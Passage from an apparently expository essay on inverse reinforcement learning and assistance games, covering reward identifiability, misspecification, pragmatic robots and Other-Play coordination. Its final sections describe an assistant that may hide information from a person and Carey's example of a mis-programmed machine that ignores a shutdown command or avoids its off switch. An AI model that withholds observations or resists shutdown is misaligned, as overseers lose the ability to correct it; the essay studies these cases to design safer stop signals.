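The last two rows differ only in the starting point. The version that didn't assume the person is roughly sensible inferred almost useless rewards, but it predicted behaviour best. When the walls in the grid moved, it correctly predicted 72% of an optimal person's actions, against 64% for the version that started near optimal. We should expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because a planner and a reward function can each be wrong and still predict well together. A developer therefore can't check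 an inferred reward function by testing how well it predicts what people do.

Shah and colleagues are cautious about their own method, because a neural network is a poor substitute for an exact planner. For the optimal person, an exact planner earned 98% of the possible reward and the learned planners about 87%. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results favour learning more than this conclusion suggests, because the exact planner was better only when its assumptions were nearly right. It did very well with the reliable people, biased or not, but it earned less than 9% with two of the noisy ones and averaged 72% over all twelve.

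All twelve kept the same planner throughout. Real people are less likely to do this, because they bring different habits to different tasks and also learn, as the people with the rotated mouse did. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer a reward function from someone who is still learning what they like, without assuming they are already noisily optimal.

### Changing the environment

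If the machine knows the planner, it can narrow down the reward function by watching the person in different environments. Amin and Singh distinguish the ambiguity this can remove from the ambiguity it can't. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Only the units and the zero point differ, so it doesn't matter which set the machine chooses. A constant reward also fits any behaviour in any environment, much as a digit that stays yellow fits any presses.

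The remaining ambiguity does matter. Suppose a person can walk straight to a destination, which is worth 1, or take a detour in two stages. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth the same under both of these reward functions:

| Reward function | First stage | Second stage | Value of the detour at 0.9 | Value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 1.6 |
| B | −9 | 12 | −9 + 0.9 × 12 = 1.8 | 0.6 |

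Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 behaves identically under A and B. The general form of this trick is potential shaping, which gives each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*) and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ to

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

In the example, Φ is −10 halfway along the detour and 0 elsewhere. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that this is essentially the only ambiguity left when the machine knows the environment and the noisy-rational planner, including the discount factor.

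A second environment can remove this ambiguity. For someone with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.8, the detour is worth more than the direct route under A and less under B, so watching that person too can help the machine distinguish A from B. Changing where the actions lead can have the same effect. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that two environments are typically enough for noisily rational people, if the environments differ in a suitable way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses the case of several people who share a reward function but act in different environments.

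Amin and Singh assume a person who always chooses optimally, whose choices carry less information because they don't show how strong a preference is. If the machine can design any environment, it still needs only a small number of them, and that number grows logarithmically. If it has to choose from a fixed set, it can repeatedly pick the environment that seems most informative and do nearly as well as the best possible selection.

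*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) does this for noisily rational experts. The machine first goes through all the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the rewards. It then repeatedly requests demonstrations in the environment that would most reduce its remaining uncertainty. It learned equally useful rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. The planner in the T-shaped maze chose its moves on a similar principle, but it had to allow for uncertainty about the signals as well as the goal.

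None of this answers Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The machine can tell A from B only because it knows how the person would act under each. If it didn't know this, it could always explain the choice of route by assuming a different planner.

### When the planner is slightly wrong

In practice, nobody knows a person's planner exactly, so it matters how much a small error affects the inferred rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), one of a series of papers on this question, shows that inference which assumes people are perfectly optimal is not robust to any error in that assumption. The noisy-rational model is more robust, because it finds a reward function whose best actions are correct as long as the person's most frequent choice in each situation is a best one, whatever pattern the mistakes follow. A wrong value of β is harmless, since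 it only rescales the rewards.

This is reassuring about occasional slips, but it doesn't cover systematic biases, where the person's usual choice is a mistake, as with the student's timetable.

Errors about the discount factor are more dangerous. Suppose the person's real rewards are in row B, their discount factor is 0.9, and they usually take the detour. A machine that assumes 0.8 would calculate the detour's value as only 0.6 and predict that they would go straight. It would wrongly reject B in favour of something like A.

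Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that an arbitrarily small error can do this. If the machine assumes 0.89 instead of 0.9, a first stage of −90 and a second of 102 are enough, because the detour is worth 1.8 to the person but only 0.78 by the machine's calculation. In the worst case, the inferred reward function ranks the possible ways of behaving in an order almost unrelated to the true one.

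The same can happen if the machine has a wrong model of how the world works, or of how the person thinks it works. Skalse and Abate imagine a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move right, up and right, or down and right. Suppose the person gets a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal move. Trying to go right then gives an average reward of 1, so they keep doing it. A machine whose model leaves out the slipperiness would infer that the person likes moving straight right, which is the only one of the three moves they dislike.

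These are worst cases, and the results don't show how often they occur. For a small error in the discount factor to matter, a large negative reward has to come just before a large positive reward that nearly cancels it. Years of training for a better-paid job roughly fit this pattern, but many choices don't. Limiting the possible rewards can help. For example, if the person gets a reward at only a single step, the discount factor no longer affects which behaviour is best. Villin and colleagues limit the size of the rewards and assume that the machine is given β. They prove that, for experts who don't fit their model, the extra error is at most proportional to how far the expert falls short of the optimum.

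Skalse and Abate also proved that for any planner that responds smoothly to rewards, a tiny error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. Someone who very slightly prefers the left-hand road might take it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference 49.75%. Telling them apart would take tens of thousands of choices. Such a reversal matters less if the preference really is that weak, because the person then loses little when the machine gets it wrong.

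The experiments are more encouraging than the theorems. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite tests in which wrong models of people led to large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Biases can even help a machine infer what a person wants if its model accounts for them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two prizes lie near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever prize they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the preference. An optimist reveals it by risking the hole to reach the larger prize.

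The machine may have no warning that its model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) says that a method based on the noisy-rational model still produces a well-defined reward function for someone who doesn't fit the model, but that function may not be the person's own. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that most IRL algorithms assume a fixed discount factor. Many people don't have one. Shah and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but takes the $100 on day 30.

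### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as behaving reasonably. It can't derive them from observation, because all the observations also fit the degenerate explanations. Shah and colleagues' requirement that the person be close to optimal is one such assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person has gone wrong.

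One might hope to avoid such assumptions by looking inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice's decision to stay in fits two exactly opposite goals. She may want the money and expect to win because her hand is so strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and expect to lose because he seems so confident.

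If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" actually represents that chance. A human brain has no named variables, so the observer would have to work out what its internal signals stand for, which is another action-to-meaning problem.

Alice's case is hard because the observer knows neither what she wants nor what she believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines the second unknown. It covers what an agent might do in new circumstances when we know only its past behaviour, which several different sets of beliefs about the world could explain. Philosophers of language had already studied a similar pair of unknowns.

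### Davidson's principle of charity

W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who must work out a completely unknown language using only its speakers' behaviour and surroundings. He concluded that no translation could be uniquely correct, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. His student Donald Davidson developed the thought experiment into what he called radical interpretation.

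Davidson's interpreter can tell which sentences a speaker holds to be true, and when. Whether a speaker holds a sentence to be true depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes, so the interpreter needs to know one to infer the other. If a speaker says "Es regnet" while it is raining, the sentence may mean that it is raining, or it may mean that the sun is out and the speaker is badly mistaken about the weather.

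Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter holds the speaker's beliefs steady while working out the meanings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence, which means that the speaker's beliefs mostly fit together, and correspondence, which means that they mostly fit the world. Under correspondence, the speaker is usually right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

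The consistency assumption resembles coherence, and it isn't enough by itself. Suppose the speaker says "Es regnet" on nine out of ten rainy days and one out of ten dry days. The sentence could mean that it is raining, in which case the speaker is wrong 10% of the time, or that it is dry, in which case the speaker is wrong 90% of the time. Both readings are consistent because each gives the sentence a fixed meaning. Correspondence favours the first because it makes the speaker right more often.

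Self-calibrating machines already rely on some charity of this kind. The interaction protocol includes the assumption that people know which digit they want, see its colour correctly and try to report it. Charity isn't enough to identify the right goal when two goals are mirrored, because the person is equally accurate under both, so the machine still has to choose informative contexts.

In IRL, the equivalent of charity is assuming that people's actions mostly serve their goals. This assumption rules out the anti-rational planner with the reversed reward function, as the near-optimal start did for Shah and colleagues. It also rules out the person who wants nothing.

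But too much charity leads to the first row of Armstrong and Mindermann's table, where the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. On that reading, the student who missed the deadline wanted to miss it. An interpreter who rejects this reading has to allow for some mistakes and know which ones people tend to make, such as underestimating how long a paper will take.

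## Assistance games, where person and machine settle on meanings together

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that using inverse reinforcement learning on a shared task amounts to assuming that the person acts in isolation while the machine watches and infers their preferences. But someone who knows that a robot is trying to help has a reason to behave differently, for instance by doing things in an order that makes the goal obvious. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) described this situation as a game between two players on the same side, which later papers call an assistance game.

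### A reward that only one player knows

The table lists the parts of the game and shows how the PIN pad with unmarked buttons could fit them.

| Part of the game | Symbol | On the PIN pad |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | *s* | The colours now on the ten digits |
| The person's action | *a*ᴴ | A press on one of the nine buttons |
| The machine's action | *a*ᴿ | Showing new colours, or entering a digit |
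| Transition rule | *T* | The chosen colours appear, or the round ends |
| Reward parameter | θ | The digit the person wants |
| Shared reward | *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) | 1 for entering the right digit, minus a small cost for every press |
| Starting probabilities | *P*₀ | Every digit is equally likely |
| Discount factor | γ | How much less a later reward counts |

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and value of θ. The person sees θ and the machine doesn't, but both know how likely each value was. In every round, both see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. The machine can't use its reward to work out θ, because its strategy may depend only on past states and actions.

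The machine aims to earn reward for the person, not to adopt the person's tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that infers from someone's morning routine that they want coffee. The robot should bring the person coffee rather than come to want coffee itself.

A solution is a pair of strategies, one for the person and one for the machine, and the best pair earns the most reward on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in at least one best pair, the machine has to track only the current state and its belief about θ, not the whole history. This makes a best pair much easier to compute than in most games with hidden information, though still hard.

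### Giving up a little reward to be understood

In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects such behaviour concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 1.00, but the robot concludes that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

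Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. The mixed pair is therefore better when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.554). A person acting alone would have no reason to choose it unless θ was exactly 0.5. So even when a robot expects a person to act as if alone, the person may do better by acting differently.

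Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in simulation. A person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then acted by itself from a random starting point. The rewards depended on either three or ten features of the grid, and they tested 500 random sets of rewards for each number of features. The robot learned by a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. In their example, a person who only collected reward went to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A person who instead chose the route to teach the robot visited both good areas. Across the simulations, the robot estimated the rewards better and lost less reward when the person taught it.

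The simulated teacher knew how the robot learned, which real users may not. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a person who was fairly reliable but not perfect. If the robot expects a perfect person, many reward functions lead to the same route, and the person can't show which one they mean.

### The PIN pad has many equally good solutions

Suppose the pad has only two buttons. The person can use the left button to mean either yellow or grey, and the machine can interpret it either way.

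| | Machine reads left as yellow | Machine reads left as grey |
|---|---|---|
| Person uses left for yellow | Right digit after 3.4 presses on average | Wrong digit |
| Person uses left for grey | Wrong digit | Right digit after 3.4 presses on average |

Both successful combinations are equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Both also earn the same reward, so the rewards give no reason to choose one over the other. With nine buttons, there are 510 usable mappings, and all work equally well if the machine knows which one the person is using, because every press still indicates a colour.

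*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar case, in which a person has a blue button and a red button, and a robot can fetch a blue or a red object. It feels natural to press the blue button for the blue object. But if the person thinks the robot will fetch the red object when they press blue, they should press blue when they want the red object, and the robot should keep fetching the red object in response.

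Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this problem to later work. For their best pair of strategies, they assume that the players can agree on what each will do before the person learns θ. Printing colours on the buttons and calibration are both ways to agree beforehand. Without an agreement, the machine can self-calibrate by treating the person's choice of equilibrium as a second unknown and inferring it along with the digit. With two buttons and well-chosen screens, this takes one extra press.

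The rules of the game don't specify the interaction protocol, so the players could agree on a code based on something other than colours. With nine buttons, they could give eight digits a button each and let the other two share the ninth, using a second press to tell them apart. That takes 1.2 presses per digit on average. Self-calibration can't find such a code because it is limited to equilibria in which people report the colour of their digit.

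### Assuming the wrong mapping

Suppose an engineer decides that left means yellow and doesn't let the machine revise that meaning. Only the digits 1 and 3 are still possible, and the person wants a 3 but uses left to mean grey.

| Screen | Colour of 1 | Colour of 3 | Person presses | Machine reads | Digit this supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grey | Yellow | Right | "Grey" | 1 |
| 2 | Yellow | Grey | Left | "Yellow" | 1 |
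| 3 | Grey | Yellow | Right | "Grey" | 1 |

If the machine assumes that one press in twenty is a mistake, each press multiplies the odds in favour of the digit 1 by 19. After three presses, the odds are 6,859 to one. The person has made no mistakes, and answering more carefully raises the odds the machine gives to the wrong digit.

A self-calibrating machine would still assign equal probability to 1 and 3 at this point, and could distinguish between them by giving both the same colour on the next screen.

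### Teaching, and expecting to be taught

People might settle on a mapping by thinking about each other. Fisac and colleagues call a person pedagogic if they choose actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and a robot pragmatic if it interprets the actions with this in mind. A literal robot assumes that the person is only doing the task.

In a cooking example from Fisac and colleagues, a person wants soup but the robot thinks they want salad. Only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn, the person waits instead of adding spinach. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added it, and switches to soup. The literal robot sees the same actions but never works out the recipe. Fisac and colleagues then simulated a version with four recipes.

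| How reliably the simulated person chooses well | Right meal with a literal robot | Right meal with a pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always | 71% | 100% |

The person in the last column teaches and the one in the middle column doesn't, so both the people and the robots differ between the two columns. The comparison also assumes that people choose in the noisily rational way described earlier, with a known β.

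This kind of reasoning can't start when the buttons are unmarked. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) builds the reasoning in four steps, beginning with a person who ignores the robot. On the PIN pad, the buttons do nothing by themselves, so this person would press either one at random, whatever their digit. A machine that expects random presses learns nothing from them. A person trying to teach that machine therefore finds both buttons useless, and a machine that expects such a teacher learns nothing either.

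Spinach identifies the dish because it belongs in only one of them, regardless of who is watching. On the pad, even a small bias would be enough to settle what a press means. If people who ignored the machine pressed left for yellow 51% of the time, a perfectly rational teacher would always press left for yellow, and a pragmatic machine would infer that mapping with certainty. If someone had the opposite habit, the machine would infer the wrong mapping with the same certainty.

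### When the person isn't teaching

In Lazarski and Fisac's example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes, starting with one block stacked on another. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall one needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one.

If the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability *b*, and the person places a block at the side, a literal robot raises that probability to

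2*b* / (1 + *b*).

The evidence is weak because someone building the tall shape might also start at the side. If *b* is 0.2, the probability of the wide shape rises only to one third, and the robot puts its block on top. A person who wants the wide shape therefore can't get it, whichever block they place first. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have started on top to avoid confusion, so it takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape.

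That is correct only if the person really does avoid confusion. Suppose the wide shape is the goal 20% of the time, and a literal person who wants the tall one starts at the side or on top equally often. These are the shares of shapes that come out right:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |
| Teaching person | 80% | 100% |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that mistaking a literal person for a teacher is never better than the opposite mistake. Let *U*(person, robot) be the payoff they share. Then

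*U*(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ *U*(teaching, literal) ≥ *U*(literal, literal) ≥ *U*(literal, pragmatic).

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a teaching person. The second holds because, when the robot is literal, a teaching person does at least as well as a literal person. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. The proof works for any game in which both players get the same payoff.

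Milli and Dragan also used demonstrations by 60 people on a grid with tiles of three colours, each colour either safe or dangerous. In one condition, people played only for their own points. In the other, they knew that a learner would see their route and that the learner's points would be added to their own. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred which colours were dangerous at least as accurately as the pragmatic one, though the difference in that condition was not significant.

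One reason is that people teach to different degrees. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the gap, since the pragmatic robot should still have come out ahead. A model that predicts people's behaviour better wouldn't necessarily help. In one of their constructed examples, a model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as a rival model, but is worse at recovering people's goals.

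Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, regardless of how well its model describes them. The block example supports both sides. A pragmatic robot is worse for a literal person who uses it once, but someone who learns how it responds can get either shape every time. Nobody can get the wide shape from the literal robot. Lazarski and Fisac assume a nearly perfectly rational person and did not test their method with people, so it is unknown how quickly users would learn how the robot responds.

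### Coordinating without labels

If nothing distinguishes one mapping from the others, a machine can look for a strategy that works under all of them. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever without communicating and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and earn 1 with each other, but they can expect only about 0.11 with a stranger trained separately. The 0.9 lever is safer because it is the only one that both players can identify without a label.

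Other-Play trains an agent with a copy of itself whose actions and observations have been randomly relabelled. It maximises

E_φ[*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where *J* is the score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged.

On the two-button pad, swapping left and right is such a relabelling. A machine that assumes left means yellow gets every digit wrong in half the games, while one that compares each press with the first succeeds in all of them, because swapping the buttons doesn't change whether two presses match. Self-calibration with two buttons works by making this comparison, so training by Other-Play would favour learning it.

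Hu and colleagues tried the method on Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and get hints about them from their partners. They treated the five suits' colours as interchangeable. The highest possible score in the game is 25.

| Training | Score with its training partner | Score with agents trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
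| Self-play with an extra task of judging cards | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| Other-Play with the same extra task | 24.1 | 22.1 |

Without Other-Play, the agents invented private codes. One used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second". Twenty members of a board-game club, who knew nothing about either agent beforehand, averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. Teams with the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks.

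The method needs some feature that stays the same when the labels change. With ten identical levers and a single choice, there is no such feature, and the best possible average score is 0.1. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with five interchangeable cards. Each agent can see where its partner is attending, so the two can converge on one card during the game. In the paper's three tests, this worked better with separately trained partners than the alternatives did. All the partners were software trained by the same method, and a machine would need some other way to follow a person's attention, such as an eye tracker.

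Ignoring labels also loses information when the partner uses them. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that agents designed to avoid special conventions fail with partners who rely on them. People have many conventions, and Fisac and colleagues expect them to tend towards the obvious pairing, blue for blue. A machine could start by assuming that pairing, as with the nods described earlier.

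### Building up a code over many rounds

A machine that sees how well each round went can learn a code by trial and error. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the person acts on a preference that may change each round. The assistant sees the action, responds, and then sees the reward. This gives it more information than the machine gets in the original game or on the PIN pad.

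The person and machine can provably learn to earn at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall whose average per round becomes negligible. Over *T* rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly like *T*^(3/4), so halving the average takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a new strategy through a series of actions, the total shortfall grows like *T*^(1/2), and halving the average takes only four times as many rounds. No fast algorithm can guarantee a share above 63% unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false.

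The proof also suggests that two learners can avoid endlessly adjusting to each other if the person changes strategy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. But the person in this model is very capable, following a prescribed algorithm that repeatedly uses all their past preferences to work out good strategies for both players. The results don't cover people who improvise.

### More goals and less shared information

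In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues study an assistance game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, a number meant to be closer to the variety of things people ask for. If all the goals were equally likely, singling one out would take at least 1,329 answers to yes-or-no questions. A machine also can't write out a hypothetical labelling for each goal, so it has to rely on the structure the goals share and on a model of how people behave. *AssistanceZero* builds on earlier techniques for modelling human behaviour, so the person's way of acting is partly known from the start, unlike the mapping on the PIN pad. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say its algorithm works in practice but has not been proven to find the best strategies.

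A game becomes harder in another way if each player sees only part of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, show that even an assistant with exactly the person's goals may then have reasons to hide information from them. The reasons depend on the model of the person:

- **A person who plays optimally** may understand the hiding itself as a message about something that only the assistant knows.
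- **A person who goes for the best immediate result** may reveal a preference only when they don't see everything. Suppose one of two restaurants is full. If the assistant mentions this, the person picks the other, and the assistant learns nothing about their taste.
- **A noisily rational person** may make more mistakes with complete information than with less.

Letting the person state their preferences directly removes the second reason. For the first, Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant's strategy as a whole withholds nothing. But that pair may require the person to use an unnatural code, and another pair may be equally good, so the players again have to settle on the same pair.

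### When the machine misreads "stop"

Choosing the wrong equilibrium is most dangerous when the person is trying to correct the machine. Suppose a robot is heading for the left door, and the person, who wants the right one, says "dog" to mean "wrong". If the robot takes "dog" to mean "correct" and assumes the person errs one time in ten, each protest multiplies by nine the robot's odds that the person wants the left door rather than the right.

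A robot can misjudge what a person wants even if it knows what "stop" means. In an assistance game, "stop" is evidence about what the person wants, and the robot weighs it against everything else it believes. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the person wants a glass moved, and assumes that people give the wrong instruction one time in ten. It is still 92% sure after one "stop" and 55% sure after two. Its confidence falls to 12% after the third, but the glass may already have fallen to the floor by then.

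*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the machine's model of rewards is wrong. Earlier work had shown that a machine uncertain about a person's wishes has a reason to accept being switched off, because the instruction is evidence of those wishes. Carey gives an example in which a programming error removes that reason.

A machine can take a safe route, worth 1, or a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which, so the risky route is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, and the machine calculates that the risky route is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than those of the safe route and of shutting down, which is worth 0. The machine therefore takes the risky route whatever it learns about θ, even if the person tells it to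 stop. The person loses 50 in one case out of twenty, or 2.5 on average, which is more than they can gain in the other cases.

### A stop signal outside the inference

Carey's remedy is to program the machine to shut down whenever it receives the command, whatever it believes about rewards. The person can then tell it to take the safe route and stop it if it takes the risky one. They earn 1 when the machine works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9.

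The faulty machine may still avoid situations in which it can receive the command. Carey considers two ways to discourage this. A large reward for shutting down would make a machine without the error shut down too, so it would do nothing useful. Giving the machine exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the button loses it some reward, but fails if avoiding the button gains it even slightly more, for example by freeing the button's parts for another use. Carey therefore proposes a small module that engineers can check thoroughly, together with a design that gives the machine a slight reason to keep the module, but leaves open how to build that design. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also keeps the off switch outside the function through which its machine learns to care for others.

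On the PIN pad, this could be a tenth button marked "cancel", which would stop the machine and also help it learn what the other buttons mean. If only 1 and 3 are possible, with opposite mappings, and the machine enters a 1, it can infer from a press on "cancel" that the digit is 3 and therefore which mapping is correct.

The drawback is that someone has to fix the meaning of at least one signal in advance, and the person has to be able to produce it reliably. This is easy if the person can press a marked button, but someone who controls a machine only through brain signals would need a calibration session for "stop", which self-calibration was supposed to avoid. The machine also can't use context to dismiss a false alarm. If it moves every three seconds and its detector mistakes 5% of ordinary brain responses for "stop", it halts about once a minute. That is a nuisance with a cursor, but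 a wheelchair might halt in the middle of a road.
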